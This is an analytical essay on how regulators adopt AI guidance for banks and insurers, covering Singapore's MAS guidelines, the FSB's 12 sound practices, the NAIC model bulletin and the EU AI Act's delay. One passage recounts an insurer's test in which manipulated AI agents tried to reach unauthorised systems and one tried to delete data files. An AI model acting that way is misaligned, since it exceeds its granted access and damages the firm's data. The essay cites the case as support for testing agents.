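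The findings also concern elected governments and welfare policy. Bank supervisors are specialists and may read technical evidence in a less partisan way, although politicians usually appoint their leaders. Two recent sets of AI guidance offer a closer look at what supervisors learn from.

### Singapore's guidelines on AI

In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In 2024 it reviewed how key banks in Singapore were using AI. That review and discussions with financial firms were the basis for the guidelines it proposed on 13 November 2025. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) contains the announcement.

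The draft covered every financial institution and every kind of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior managers were to oversee AI risk. Firms were to find out where they used AI, keep an inventory, and assess how much each use mattered, based on the AI's impact, its complexity, and how far the firm relied on it. They were then to apply controls in proportion to that assessment, such as testing, monitoring, human oversight, and checks on data and fairness. A bank that used AI to approve small-business loans would presumably rate it highly on impact and reliance even if the model was simple.

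The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The day before, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and financial markets in Asia, wrote that it strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting stability, consumers and market integrity.

On 20 March, while MAS was still reviewing the comments, it published a toolkit that industry had developed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, describes the developers as a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others. The main document is a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* notes that the handbook's four parts mirror the proposed guidelines. A supplement contains case studies of individual firms, with the difficulties they met and the lessons they learned. The consortium plans to update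 the handbook periodically.

The toolkit is good evidence that firms can follow the draft, but weaker evidence that doing so prevents harm. Most contributors were firms that MAS supervises, and they had little reason to volunteer cases where the AI failed even though they had followed the draft carefully.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: stronger oversight with clear accountability, management of AI risks throughout the life cycle, management of third-party AI risks, and application in proportion to risk. MAS kept its broad approach after the consultation, in which respondents expressed "strong support" for principles and proportionality, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

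The clearest change was to the timetable. Linklaters' *Singapore* records that MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period. Under the final text, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, but they have until 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls and capabilities. A bank in Singapore with the small-business model would therefore need someone accountable for it, an inventory entry and a risk assessment in the first year. It could take another year to bring its testing and monitoring in line with the expectations.

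MAS also gave third-party AI more prominence, moving it from a list of life-cycle controls in the draft to one of the four main expectations in its announcement of the final guidelines. Firms are accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank would therefore remain accountable to MAS if a vendor's credit model wrongly rejected seasonal businesses.

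MAS has kept AI agents within its guidelines, but it plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about what further guidance on them would be useful. This is a sensible way to handle a technology with so little history. US regulators, by contrast, decided to leave agents out of their model risk guidance.

The longer timetable could mean that MAS learned from firms what was feasible. It could equally reflect political learning, since firms usually want more time whether or not they need it. Neither explanation involves evidence that similar guidelines had reduced losses or mistakes in another country. MAS mentioned other authorities in its announcement, but it cited their attention to AI risk, not the results of their policies.

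### The FSB's 12 sound practices

The Financial Stability Board assessed AI's implications for financial stability in 2017 and 2024. In October 2025 it reported on how authorities could monitor AI, using a survey of its members, interviews with them, public information and industry outreach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). It then turned to what financial firms should do.

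The result was the FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chaired the committee responsible, and Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led its work on AI. Ho had spoken for MAS when it proposed the Singaporean guidelines seven months earlier. Campbell reports that Bowman was working with foreign regulators to put more emphasis on innovation. According to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026), the FSB worked on an "accelerated timeframe" and intended the final report as a product of the US G20 presidency.

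The report offers firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy and board oversight, clear accountability, a framework for AI risk with proper documentation, and the ability to adapt. Six apply to particular uses of AI: assessing how much each use matters, choosing a suitable system, looking after the data, understanding how far the firm can explain the outputs, testing and monitoring performance, and keeping appropriate human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

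Most of this would be familiar to a bank that had followed the 2011 American guidance on models. The FSB adds more on data, security and suppliers, and ties the level of human oversight to a system's autonomy. It also warns that not adopting AI may carry risks, such as failing to catch fraud.

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB disclaims any intention to set an international standard. It also did not develop them to address the risks of frontier AI models, although the law firm Orrick (2026) points out that some would help firms respond to those risks. The FSB nonetheless "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises financial institutions to consider comparing their governance with them.

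The FSB (2026) lists responses from about 120 organisations and individuals. The respondents include JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Visa, several small American banks, trade associations from countries including Brazil and Japan, and many companies that sell AI governance or security products. Only a few are public authorities, among them the Bank of Russia and South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority. No leading developer of frontier models is on the list, even though much of the debate about suppliers concerns such developers.

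The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, broadly supported the FSB's draft but did not want it treated as a set of requirements. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to present its case studies as illustrations and its references to particular security frameworks and inventory tools as examples. It also opposed any suggestion that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that automated alerts and independent tests may work better for low-risk internal tools than having a person review outputs only so that a human is involved.

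GFMA's most substantial complaint was that AI providers may not disclose what a bank needs to know to manage the systems it buys. Large banks may also lack the bargaining power to get better terms or the practical ability to switch. GFMA wanted the FSB to acknowledge this problem openly and to treat dependence on a few providers as a risk to the whole financial system that no single bank can solve. This request suits GFMA's members, since it would reduce what supervisors can expect of them, but the argument is sound. MAS's accountability rule gives a bank a reason to press its vendor for information but doesn't require the vendor to provide it.

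A few respondents asked about evidence. Devin, who responded as an individual, asked whether the final practices should specify the evidence needed to verify decisions made with the help of AI. The British assurance firm EthicAI, in its *Response to Consultation*, pointed to the gap between what organisations attest to and what an independent assessor finds. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has a financial interest in raising this, but the concern is relevant because the FSB had relied heavily on firms' own accounts.

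The FSB kept all 12 practices in its final report, published on 15 October 2026, and left them voluntary. The revisions added considerations about agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risk, according to DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026). The additions on transparency and third parties cover subjects that GFMA had pressed, although other respondents may have pressed them too. The consultation seems to have led the FSB to refine the practices but not to reconsider which ones to include.

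### Common practice and evidence of results

The FSB drew its practices mainly from earlier work by itself and other authorities, contributions from firms and their technology vendors, and case studies of firms' use of AI. Such sources can show what well-run firms do and what they find difficult, but not that a practice reduces losses, because that would require a comparison with firms that lacked it.

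Some of the material covers results, but mostly the results of using AI rather than of controlling it. For example, financial institutions told authorities that AI had made their customer identity checks faster and more accurate. That is a reason to adopt AI, but it is little help in deciding which controls to put around it. A case study of a large life insurer is more relevant. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests found a serious fault before it could do harm, which is evidence in favour of testing agents. However, this is only one case, and an insurer whose tests had missed such a fault would have had nothing to report.

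Skadden is therefore right that the practices consolidate expectations already emerging among major regulators. MAS and the FSB mostly collected common practice. They learned something about feasibility, but there is little sign in either case that results elsewhere changed the odds of adoption, which is the kind of learning Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet measured.

The two texts are also far from independent. Ho worked on both, and the FSB cites MAS's 2024 paper on AI alongside documents from Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada. A supervisor in another country who finds the same advice in Singapore's guidelines and the FSB's report should treat it as little more than one opinion.

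Supervisors can reasonably reply that sharing practices is useful even before anyone knows the outcomes. Banks are adopting AI now, and Ho presented the FSB's practices as help for firms in "a rapidly changing technology landscape". The FSB wants supervisors and firms to share information, and it intends to revise the practices as the technology changes.

The Bayesian example supports this reply up to a point. Suppose an independent review of the small-business model would save the bank $2 million if such reviews work. At a 30% chance of working, the expected saving is $600,000. A $200,000 review is therefore worthwhile without any foreign evidence. An $800,000 review is not, but it would be if a peer's report raised the chance to 46%, and the expected saving to about $920,000. Evidence from abroad changes the decision only for controls of moderate cost. An inventory of AI systems is probably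 cheap enough to justify on common sense alone, but a separate validation team for every kind of AI probably isn't.

The reply is weaker if nobody collects the outcomes later. Authorities that monitor AI in finance face inconsistent definitions, limited data and difficulty judging how critical a given AI service is, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FSB Releases Follow-Up Report on AI in Finance* (2025). Common practices could help, since firms that define and list their AI systems the same way can also report failures the same way. But if all large firms adopt the same controls at about the same time, supervisors will have few firms without those controls to compare them with. Differences between countries would then be the best remaining evidence, and supervisors would need a baseline of failures recorded before the Singaporean expectations take effect in October 2027.

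## Emulating respected regulators

A regulator with no evidence about a rule's results may still adopt it because the regulators it respects already have it. This can be sensible for the officials in charge, because they are less exposed if the rule fails. The commissioner of a small insurance department has to defend a failed AI rule alone if the department wrote it, but can point out that other regulators made the same mistake if the department copied a well-known text.

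In emulation, as Gilardi describes it, officials shift from asking what a rule would do (a "logic of consequences") to asking what rules a regulator like theirs ought to have (a "logic of appropriateness").

### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell tried to explain why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, which they called institutional isomorphism. They argued that organisations compete for legitimacy as well as for customers and resources. Uncertainty is one cause of resemblance, because an organisation that doesn't understand a technology, or can't tell what success would look like, tends to model itself on one that seems successful or legitimate. Professional norms are another, because people who took the same courses and attend the same conferences come to agree on how a competent organisation works. An examiner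 who learned to ask for a model inventory at one agency will probably ask for one at the next, whether or not anyone has measured what inventories achieve.

A regulator that copies a respected regulator's rule under uncertainty can also be learning from it. If the respected regulator studied the rule carefully before adopting it, rather than copying it from someone else, its decision is weak evidence that the rule works.

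In 1997 John Meyer and three colleagues applied similar ideas to whole countries. They argued that many national institutions and policies derive from worldwide models, which spread through a shared global culture and international associations. A government adopts such a policy because modern states are supposed to have it, even if it isn't copying a particular country. Gilardi cites research finding that domestic conditions were crucial to the adoption of women's suffrage until the 1930s, but that international influences later became more important. The theory also implies that some countries will adopt policies that suit them badly, which makes decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, more likely.

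In Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's account, promoters of such a norm first have to persuade governments to accept it. Once about a third of the potential adopters have done so, a "cascade" begins, in which governments conform partly to protect their standing. Gilardi adds that the burden of proof shifts from supporters, who initially have to show that a policy is necessary, to opponents, who later have to explain why their country should do without it.

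These theories suggest four signs of emulation. The adopter borrows its peers' wording, adapts the text little to local conditions, acts even if few of the firms it supervises use AI, and times its decision without regard to evidence of results. Counting earlier adopters isn't enough to show emulation, because researchers have used that count to measure learning as well as norms.

### The NAIC Model Bulletin

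American insurance is a good place to look for these signs because each state regulates its own market and publishes its own dated text. On 4 December 2023 the state commissioners' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, with blanks for the state's name and citations to its statutes (NAIC, 2023).

The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws on unfair trade practices, claims and rates still apply when they use AI. It creates no new law, but the state's insurance department expects every insurer to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, including systems from vendors, and should provide for telling affected consumers that AI is in use. Insurers should also keep an inventory of their predictive models, document how they developed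 them, validate them, and watch for drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. These controls on predictive models closely resemble the 2011 American guidance for banks.

The final part lists what examiners may request, such as the written programme, test results and vendor contracts. Insurers may also use "alternative means" to demonstrate that they comply with the law. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, call the guidance strong but would add measurable benchmarks. For example, they suggest recommending how often insurers should test their models and what insurers should tell a consumer after an adverse decision.

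By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to an NAIC status map (2026). Mississippi followed on 22 July, bringing the total to at least 25 states and the District. Adoption was much faster early on. By the NAIC's dates, 13 jurisdictions adopted the bulletin in the first half of 2024, eight in the second half and four in 2025. Cole and colleagues count 15 in the first half of 2024, but they include Delaware and New Jersey, which the NAIC dates to February 2025.

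Adoption slowed at the point where norm cascade theory would predict an acceleration. On 9 August 2024, about six months after the first adoption, West Virginia became the seventeenth adopter, bringing the total to a third of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Only nine more adoptions are on record for the following two years.

### How closely the texts match

*Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, by the law firm Quarles, found that the 24 adopters it counted by March 2025 had made "little to no material changes" to the bulletin. Individual texts mostly support this. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) and the Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026) both repeat the NAIC's sentence "AI is transforming the insurance industry".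 Both also use the NAIC's wording that an insurer's programme should be "tailored to and proportionate with" its use of AI.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared good sentences. The NAIC capitalised "Data Currency" like a defined term but never defined it. Wisconsin and Mississippi kept the capitals and also left the term undefined. The NAIC also told insurers, in a numbered list, to avoid unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement practices. Mississippi removed the second item but left the colon that had introduced the list. Venezuela's reference to the Mexican constitution is a more embarrassing mistake but the same kind of evidence.

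The map can still overstate the similarity. The NAIC warns that it has not determined whether each state's text contains every element of the model. Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, reports that an NAIC representative told regulators in April 2026 that about half the states had adopted the bulletin "in full or in part".

Connecticut made some of the clearest changes. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) requires insurers based in the state to file an annual certification about their use of AI and to describe any alternative means of compliance they rely on. It also says that insurers "must", rather than "should", act to minimise AI's risks to consumers. The certification was probably carried over, since the bulletin replaced a 2022 notice on big data that already had one, according to Day Pitney's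 *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

*Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) describes how a committee of commissioners debated the bulletin's final draft. An insurers' trade association objected that "bias" appeared in five places without a definition and set a standard detached from insurance law. A consumer advocate proposed "unfair discrimination" instead. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, suggested deleting "bias" because regulators didn't agree on what it meant. The committee kept the word, and Iowa abstained.

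Iowa adopted the bulletin eleven months later, after about three weeks of public comment, and added a footnote. In the footnote, the Iowa Insurance Division's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2024) defines bias as "a distortion or error in statistical analysis that produces inaccurate results". Suppose a home insurer's model correctly predicts average yearly claims of $1,200 in one neighbourhood and $800 in another. The model shows no bias under Iowa's definition, but an examiner in a state that left the word undefined could still ask for a bias analysis if the neighbourhoods differ by race and the model uses credit history, which may be a proxy for race. Iowa's bulletin has a separate instruction to avoid unfair discrimination, so the footnote mainly affects what insurers have to test and document.

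Four large states have their own rules. Texas, California and Colorado issued theirs before the NAIC finished its model, so they had less need of it. New York issued a circular letter in July 2024. California's 2022 bulletin concerned allegations of racial bias in the industry. Colorado went furthest, with a 2023 regulation that requires life insurers to check whether their use of outside consumer data and predictive models results in unfair racial discrimination, and to remedy any they find. In 2025 it extended the regulation to car and health insurers, Cole and colleagues report.

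### Deliberate coordination

Copying could also have been the bulletin's purpose. Representatives of 15 states drafted it together and released three versions for comment, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. The NAIC quotes Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, calling the work "a collaborative effort". On this reading, states use a common text because it saves scarce expertise, gives a department with no data scientists a better bulletin than it could have written alone, and spares an insurer that operates in 25 states from answering 25 different sets of questions.

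Coordination explains the borrowed wording and the lack of local adaptation at least as well as emulation does. The extent of AI use doesn't point to emulation either, because even a small state probably supervises insurers that use AI. In NAIC surveys between 2021 and 2025, the share of insurers that used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it ranged from 58% in life insurance to 88% in car insurance. The surveys covered mainly larger companies in up to 16 states, but many of these companies sell across the country.

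States can't have adopted the bulletin because of its results. Alaska adopted the text within two months of its publication, before there were any results to study. Well over a year later, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* still found no sign of significant enforcement in the adopting states. This timing is consistent with emulation, but also with states wanting a common rule.

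Coordination is therefore the better explanation for the states that helped write the bulletin, and probably for many early adopters. Connecticut and Iowa gave up some uniformity to get a text they preferred, so they had evidently considered its contents. Emulation is more plausible for a late adopter that changed almost nothing, such as Mississippi. By July 2026 it could have drawn on more than two years of other states' experience, but its definitions still cover generative AI and not AI agents, as the NAIC's did in 2023. Even so, Mississippi may simply have wanted the same text as about half the other states, and the bulletin alone can't show which explanation is right.

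### Shared words, different requirements

The vocabulary of AI guidance has spread more widely than any single text. Hilton reports that 42 countries, including the United States, had adopted the OECD's 2019 AI principles by the time the NAIC based its own 2020 principles on them. The 2023 bulletin and the Wisconsin and Mississippi bulletins all refer insurers to the NAIC's principles. Terms such as accountability and transparency therefore reached Mississippi insurers from the OECD through the NAIC.

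Most countries' frameworks for AI in finance draw on the same principles, according to The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026), an industry report that argues against new AI-specific rules. It lists human-centricity, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Some of these terms predate the OECD's AI principles. MAS's 2018 principles, for example, already included accountability and transparency. Two authorities that use the same term may both have taken it from an older source.

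The Global City also finds that countries differ widely in how they put the shared principles into practice. Four common terms show how much the requirements can vary.

| Term | In the NAIC's bulletin | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Insurers match controls to their own assessment of the risk to consumers | The EU's AI Act itself classifies uses such as credit scoring as high-risk |
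| Human oversight | The extent of human involvement is one factor in assessing risk | In California, a licensed clinician has to decide whether treatment is medically necessary |
| Explainability | How well the insurer can explain an outcome to the affected consumer | For the FSB, how far the firm itself can explain an AI system's outputs |
| Accountability | Senior managers answer to the board for the AI programme | In the UK, senior managers are personally responsible to regulators for their areas |

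A health insurer that uses AI to help reject claims could follow the NAIC's bulletin without having a person review every rejection, provided its other controls were strong enough. In California, a person would have to review every rejection based on medical necessity. Loose wording lets authorities with different aims agree on a text. The commissioners left "bias" undefined and reached agreement, but their states can now apply the word differently.

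### The human in the loop

Of these phrases, "human in the loop" is perhaps the easiest to copy, because it sounds reassuring and fits into any guideline. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability. About three weeks later, the FSB's draft practices kept human oversight but tied its level to how autonomously a system acts.

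An example shows the problem with the phrase. Suppose a claims officer has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If eight decisions are wrong and the officer notices two, the other six go through with the officer's approval. A manager who is accountable for the results might instead send the officer only the 40 most doubtful cases, with 12 minutes for each. If those cases include six of the mistakes and the officer finds five, only three of the original eight get through. This halves the errors even though 90% of the decisions get no human review, but it works only if the insurer can tell which cases are doubtful.

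Accountability also has a weakness, because it often takes effect after the harm. A patient who goes without treatment gains little if the insurer later disciplines a manager. That makes California's requirement easier to defend, although a hurried clinician could also approve rejections without reading them. Regulators would do better to ask whether the reviewer has the time, competence and authority to overrule the system. The 2011 American guidance set similar standards for people who challenge a bank's models.

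### Telling emulation from learning

An investigator reading an authority's file on a new rule should start with the citations. If the file cites other authorities' guidance but not what happened after they issued it, the authority was probably emulating or coordinating. Mississippi's bulletin cites the NAIC's principles and the state's own statutes, but no results. *AI in financial services*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in October 2026, collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. A foreign regulator can learn more from examples of failure than from another list of principles, although examples don't measure how much a practice helps.

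An impact assessment is stronger evidence of learning if it uses local figures and could have led to a different decision. For an insurance department, that would mean estimating how many of its insurers use AI, what harm their systems cause and what a written programme would cost. But an authority may carry out an assessment as a formality, because good regulators are supposed to do one. Gilardi lists regulatory impact analysis among the policies that have themselves spread from country to country. The dates in the file can help identify a formality, since an assessment that officials wrote after choosing the rule can't have informed the choice.

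The most telling evidence of why an authority adopted the rule comes later, if the rule works badly. An authority that adopted it for its expected results has a reason to change it, while one that adopted it for appearances can leave it alone as long as its peers do. American insurance regulators don't yet have much evidence of how well their bulletin works. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reports that in October 2025 they were divided over whether to follow it with a model law. Cole and colleagues propose that insurers report their use of AI in a supplement to their annual statements. That would show how use and governance change over time, but regulators would also need figures on errors and complaints to judge whether the bulletin helps.

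A similar test will apply if Canada or the UK loosens its guidance on banks' models now that the American agencies have withdrawn their 2011 guidance. If the supervisor's file on the decision contains evidence of how the models performed under the old expectations, the supervisor has probably learned something. A supervisor that cites only the American decision may be emulating the United States, or trying to stop its banks from moving business there.

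## Competing through AI rules

Rules affect where firms do business, so a regulator may change its own rules in response to a rival's. A regulator that fears losing banks to a neighbour may loosen its guidance, a pattern often called a race to the bottom. A regulator may instead tighten its guidance, because customers trust well-supervised firms or because local firms want to sell in a stricter market. Or it may postpone its plans until its rivals act.

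Delay can happen even when everyone would gain from acting. Suppose AI guidance would save each of two neighbouring financial centres $5 million a year in losses and cost each centre's banks $2 million. If both centres issue it, each gains $3 million. If only one does, business worth $6 million moves to the other, and the centre that acted ends up $3 million worse off. Each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, unless the two can make an agreement that both will keep.

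### The Brussels effect

Upward competition is best known as the Brussels effect, a term that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies follow an EU rule in countries where no law requires them to, and de jure when other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

A company that sells hiring software worldwide can illustrate Bradford's five conditions for the de facto form. The EU market has to be large enough that the company would rather comply than leave. The EU needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Its rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, or the company would have nothing to change. Customers must be unable to avoid the rules easily, and an employer in Lyon is unlikely to relocate outside the EU to buy different software. Finally,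 it has to be difficult or expensive for the company to make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

The last condition explains much of what companies do. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them, presumably because making phones with two kinds of port would have been costly. Websites, however, can easily detect which country a visitor is in. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that 28% of 525 leading sites showed cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking, in every country it studied. Other sites showed them mainly in the EU. On average, the 525 sites also made about half as many connections to trackers for visitors in Germany or Spain as for visitors outside the EU. Many companies had evidently complied with European law in Europe and carried on as before elsewhere.

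The de jure form involves more than competition. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists four routes: governments copy an EU law voluntarily, the EU promotes it in international bodies, companies lobby for it, or the EU attaches trade conditions. A government that copies a law may be learning or emulating, and one that yields to trade conditions is responding to coercion. Lobbying is the competitive route, because a company that already follows the EU rule everywhere has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same costs on its domestic rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung describe this lobbying as common for American and Californian rules, but they know of only one EU rule that has spread this way, an environmental management scheme.

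### One version or two

Suppose the hiring-software company has decided to stay in the EU and paid to make its product comply there. It now has to choose what to sell elsewhere. Applying the strict rule everywhere would cost $4 million, mostly for extra staff to monitor the system. Keeping two versions would cost $10 million, because the company would need to train a second model, maintain separate software and document both. A single version is $6 million cheaper, so the company sells the European product in Brazil too, even if no Brazilian law requires it.

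Revenue can reverse this result. If the strict version is less convenient and loses the company $7 million in profit outside the EU, a single version costs $11 million in total, and two versions become the better choice. If customers there see European compliance as a sign of quality, the case for a single version gets stronger.

The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. Siegmann and Anderljung call early divergence "early forking". A rule about training data may require the company to train a new model. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as AI may require only one extra line on the screen, which the company can show to Europeans alone. Tesla reduced its Autopilot functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

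A bank that receives supervisory guidance usually faces different costs. Suppose a British bank has a subsidiary in Singapore, where MAS expects a more thorough review of credit models than other supervisors do. Extending that review to the bank's 20 credit models in other countries would cost $200,000 per model, or $4 million in total. Keeping a separate standard for Singapore would cost only $1 million, mainly for a second set of policies and staff training. The bank already has separate models because borrowers in Singapore differ from those in Britain, and each subsidiary has its own managers, records and supervisor.

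| | Hiring-software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the strict rule everywhere | $4 million | $4 million |
| Keep separate versions | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Separate versions |

Siegmann and Anderljung write that financial companies already spend heavily on adapting products to each country's law, and that national or regional firms tend to do the credit scoring of individuals. Banks are therefore probably less inclined to apply a local supervisor's guidance in their other markets than manufacturers are to apply one market's product rules elsewhere.

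This argument is weaker for some parts of the guidance. A bank may find it easier to keep one inventory of AI systems for the whole group than a separate one for each country, even if it tests the models locally. A home supervisor that examines the whole group can also insist on a common standard. A vendor that sells the same AI system to banks in twenty countries is in a similar position to the hiring-software company. If MAS's rule on third-party AI leads Singaporean banks to demand better documentation, the vendor may find it simplest to give every customer the same documents.

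### A forecast for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the main test of the Brussels effect for AI. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including some in hiring, medical devices and credit scoring of individuals. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess whether the system complies before they sell it.

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, based on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices, plausible for software that manages workers, and possible for the large general-purpose models that other products rely on. They did not expect a strong de facto effect for credit scoring. They thought the most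 important de jure effect might be that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems became an international "gold standard".

They suggested that legislators might add duties for general-purpose models, and the final Act, in force since August 2024, includes them. They also noted that although the Commission had estimated that the draft would add 6–10% to investment in developing a high-risk system, a study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%.

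The early evidence of a de facto effect is weak. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers still used the terms of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This finding shouldn't count for much, because the Act's main effects are unlikely to appear in privacy policies. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This is a more serious problem for the forecast, because the Brussels effect requires companies to stay in the EU market and a late launch is a partial exit.

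Other governments have not treated the Act as a gold standard either. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore favour non-binding approaches and international harmonisation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and all the EU's member states supported a joint statement on AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement did not explicitly refer to the Act as a major source of inspiration, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025).

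EU technology law can still serve as a model abroad. *The Diffusion of Digital Competition Regulation*, a Berkeley dissertation, traces the spread of digital competition rules across six countries, including Japan, India and Brazil, and finds that the EU's Digital Markets Act has become a global template. Developing countries often made their versions tougher, with lower thresholds, a broader scope and higher penalties. The AI Act's weak influence so far may therefore reflect its subject or timing more than a general decline in the EU's influence.

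### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the member states' approval to 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

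The compliance deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Credit assessment is in the first group, according to the National Law Review, so a European bank that scores individual borrowers has 16 more months to comply. The forecast for high-risk systems therefore remains largely untested.

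The EU gave both practical and competitive reasons for the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists delays in naming the national authorities that would enforce the rules and a lack of the technical standards that companies would use to comply. These problems would have existed even without competition from other countries for AI investment. They also weaken one assumption behind the 2022 forecast, which counted the EU's capacity to regulate as a strength.

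Officials were just as open about the competitive reasons. Niestadt cites Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which warned that excessive regulation could hold EU companies back "compared to other blocs". When the member states approved the delay, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, had defended the original proposal by warning against Europe "failing to keep up", as quoted by Mondaq.

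A change made during the negotiations helps to separate the two sets of reasons. The Commission had wanted the duties for stand-alone systems to start six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates instead, and the final law has them. Missing standards can't explain this change, because the duties will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much sooner. The official explanation is legal certainty, which is reasonable because companies can plan better around a fixed date. The EU may also have wanted to give companies the longest delay on offer, but this is an inference.

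Pressure from the United States is another possible motive. Crum reported in August 2025 that American objections to EU digital rules, and similar complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. If the EU acted because of trade threats, that was closer to coercion than to competition for investment.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would directly save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, which is unlikely to draw many AI companies to Europe. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that they went far beyond technical changes.

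Although the Omnibus loosened some rules, it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and it halved a proposed six-month grace period for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content. Competition seems to have affected rules that companies found expensive more than rules with strong public support.

### Experiment and strategy

Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right way to think about AI regulation. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which authorities share broad goals but don't know which rules will achieve them. They try different rules, monitor one another's results and copy selectively, and no single authority sets the standard. The EU would be as likely to borrow from others as to have them borrow from it.

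One of Crum's reasons is that AI's risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, so regulators have to weigh its potential benefits against its dangers without established policies to build on. Another is that companies may welcome regulation because they can't earn the public's trust on their own. He also considers the Act mostly procedural and open-ended, which would make it a poor template but a reasonable experiment.

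The experimentalist account describes regulators' uncertainty well. MAS plans to consult again on AI agents in 2027, and the EU amended its AI law before the main duties applied. But at present, authorities are trying different rules while doing little of the joint monitoring that the theory requires. The FSB and MAS learned mostly from common practice, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before anyone could measure their effects.

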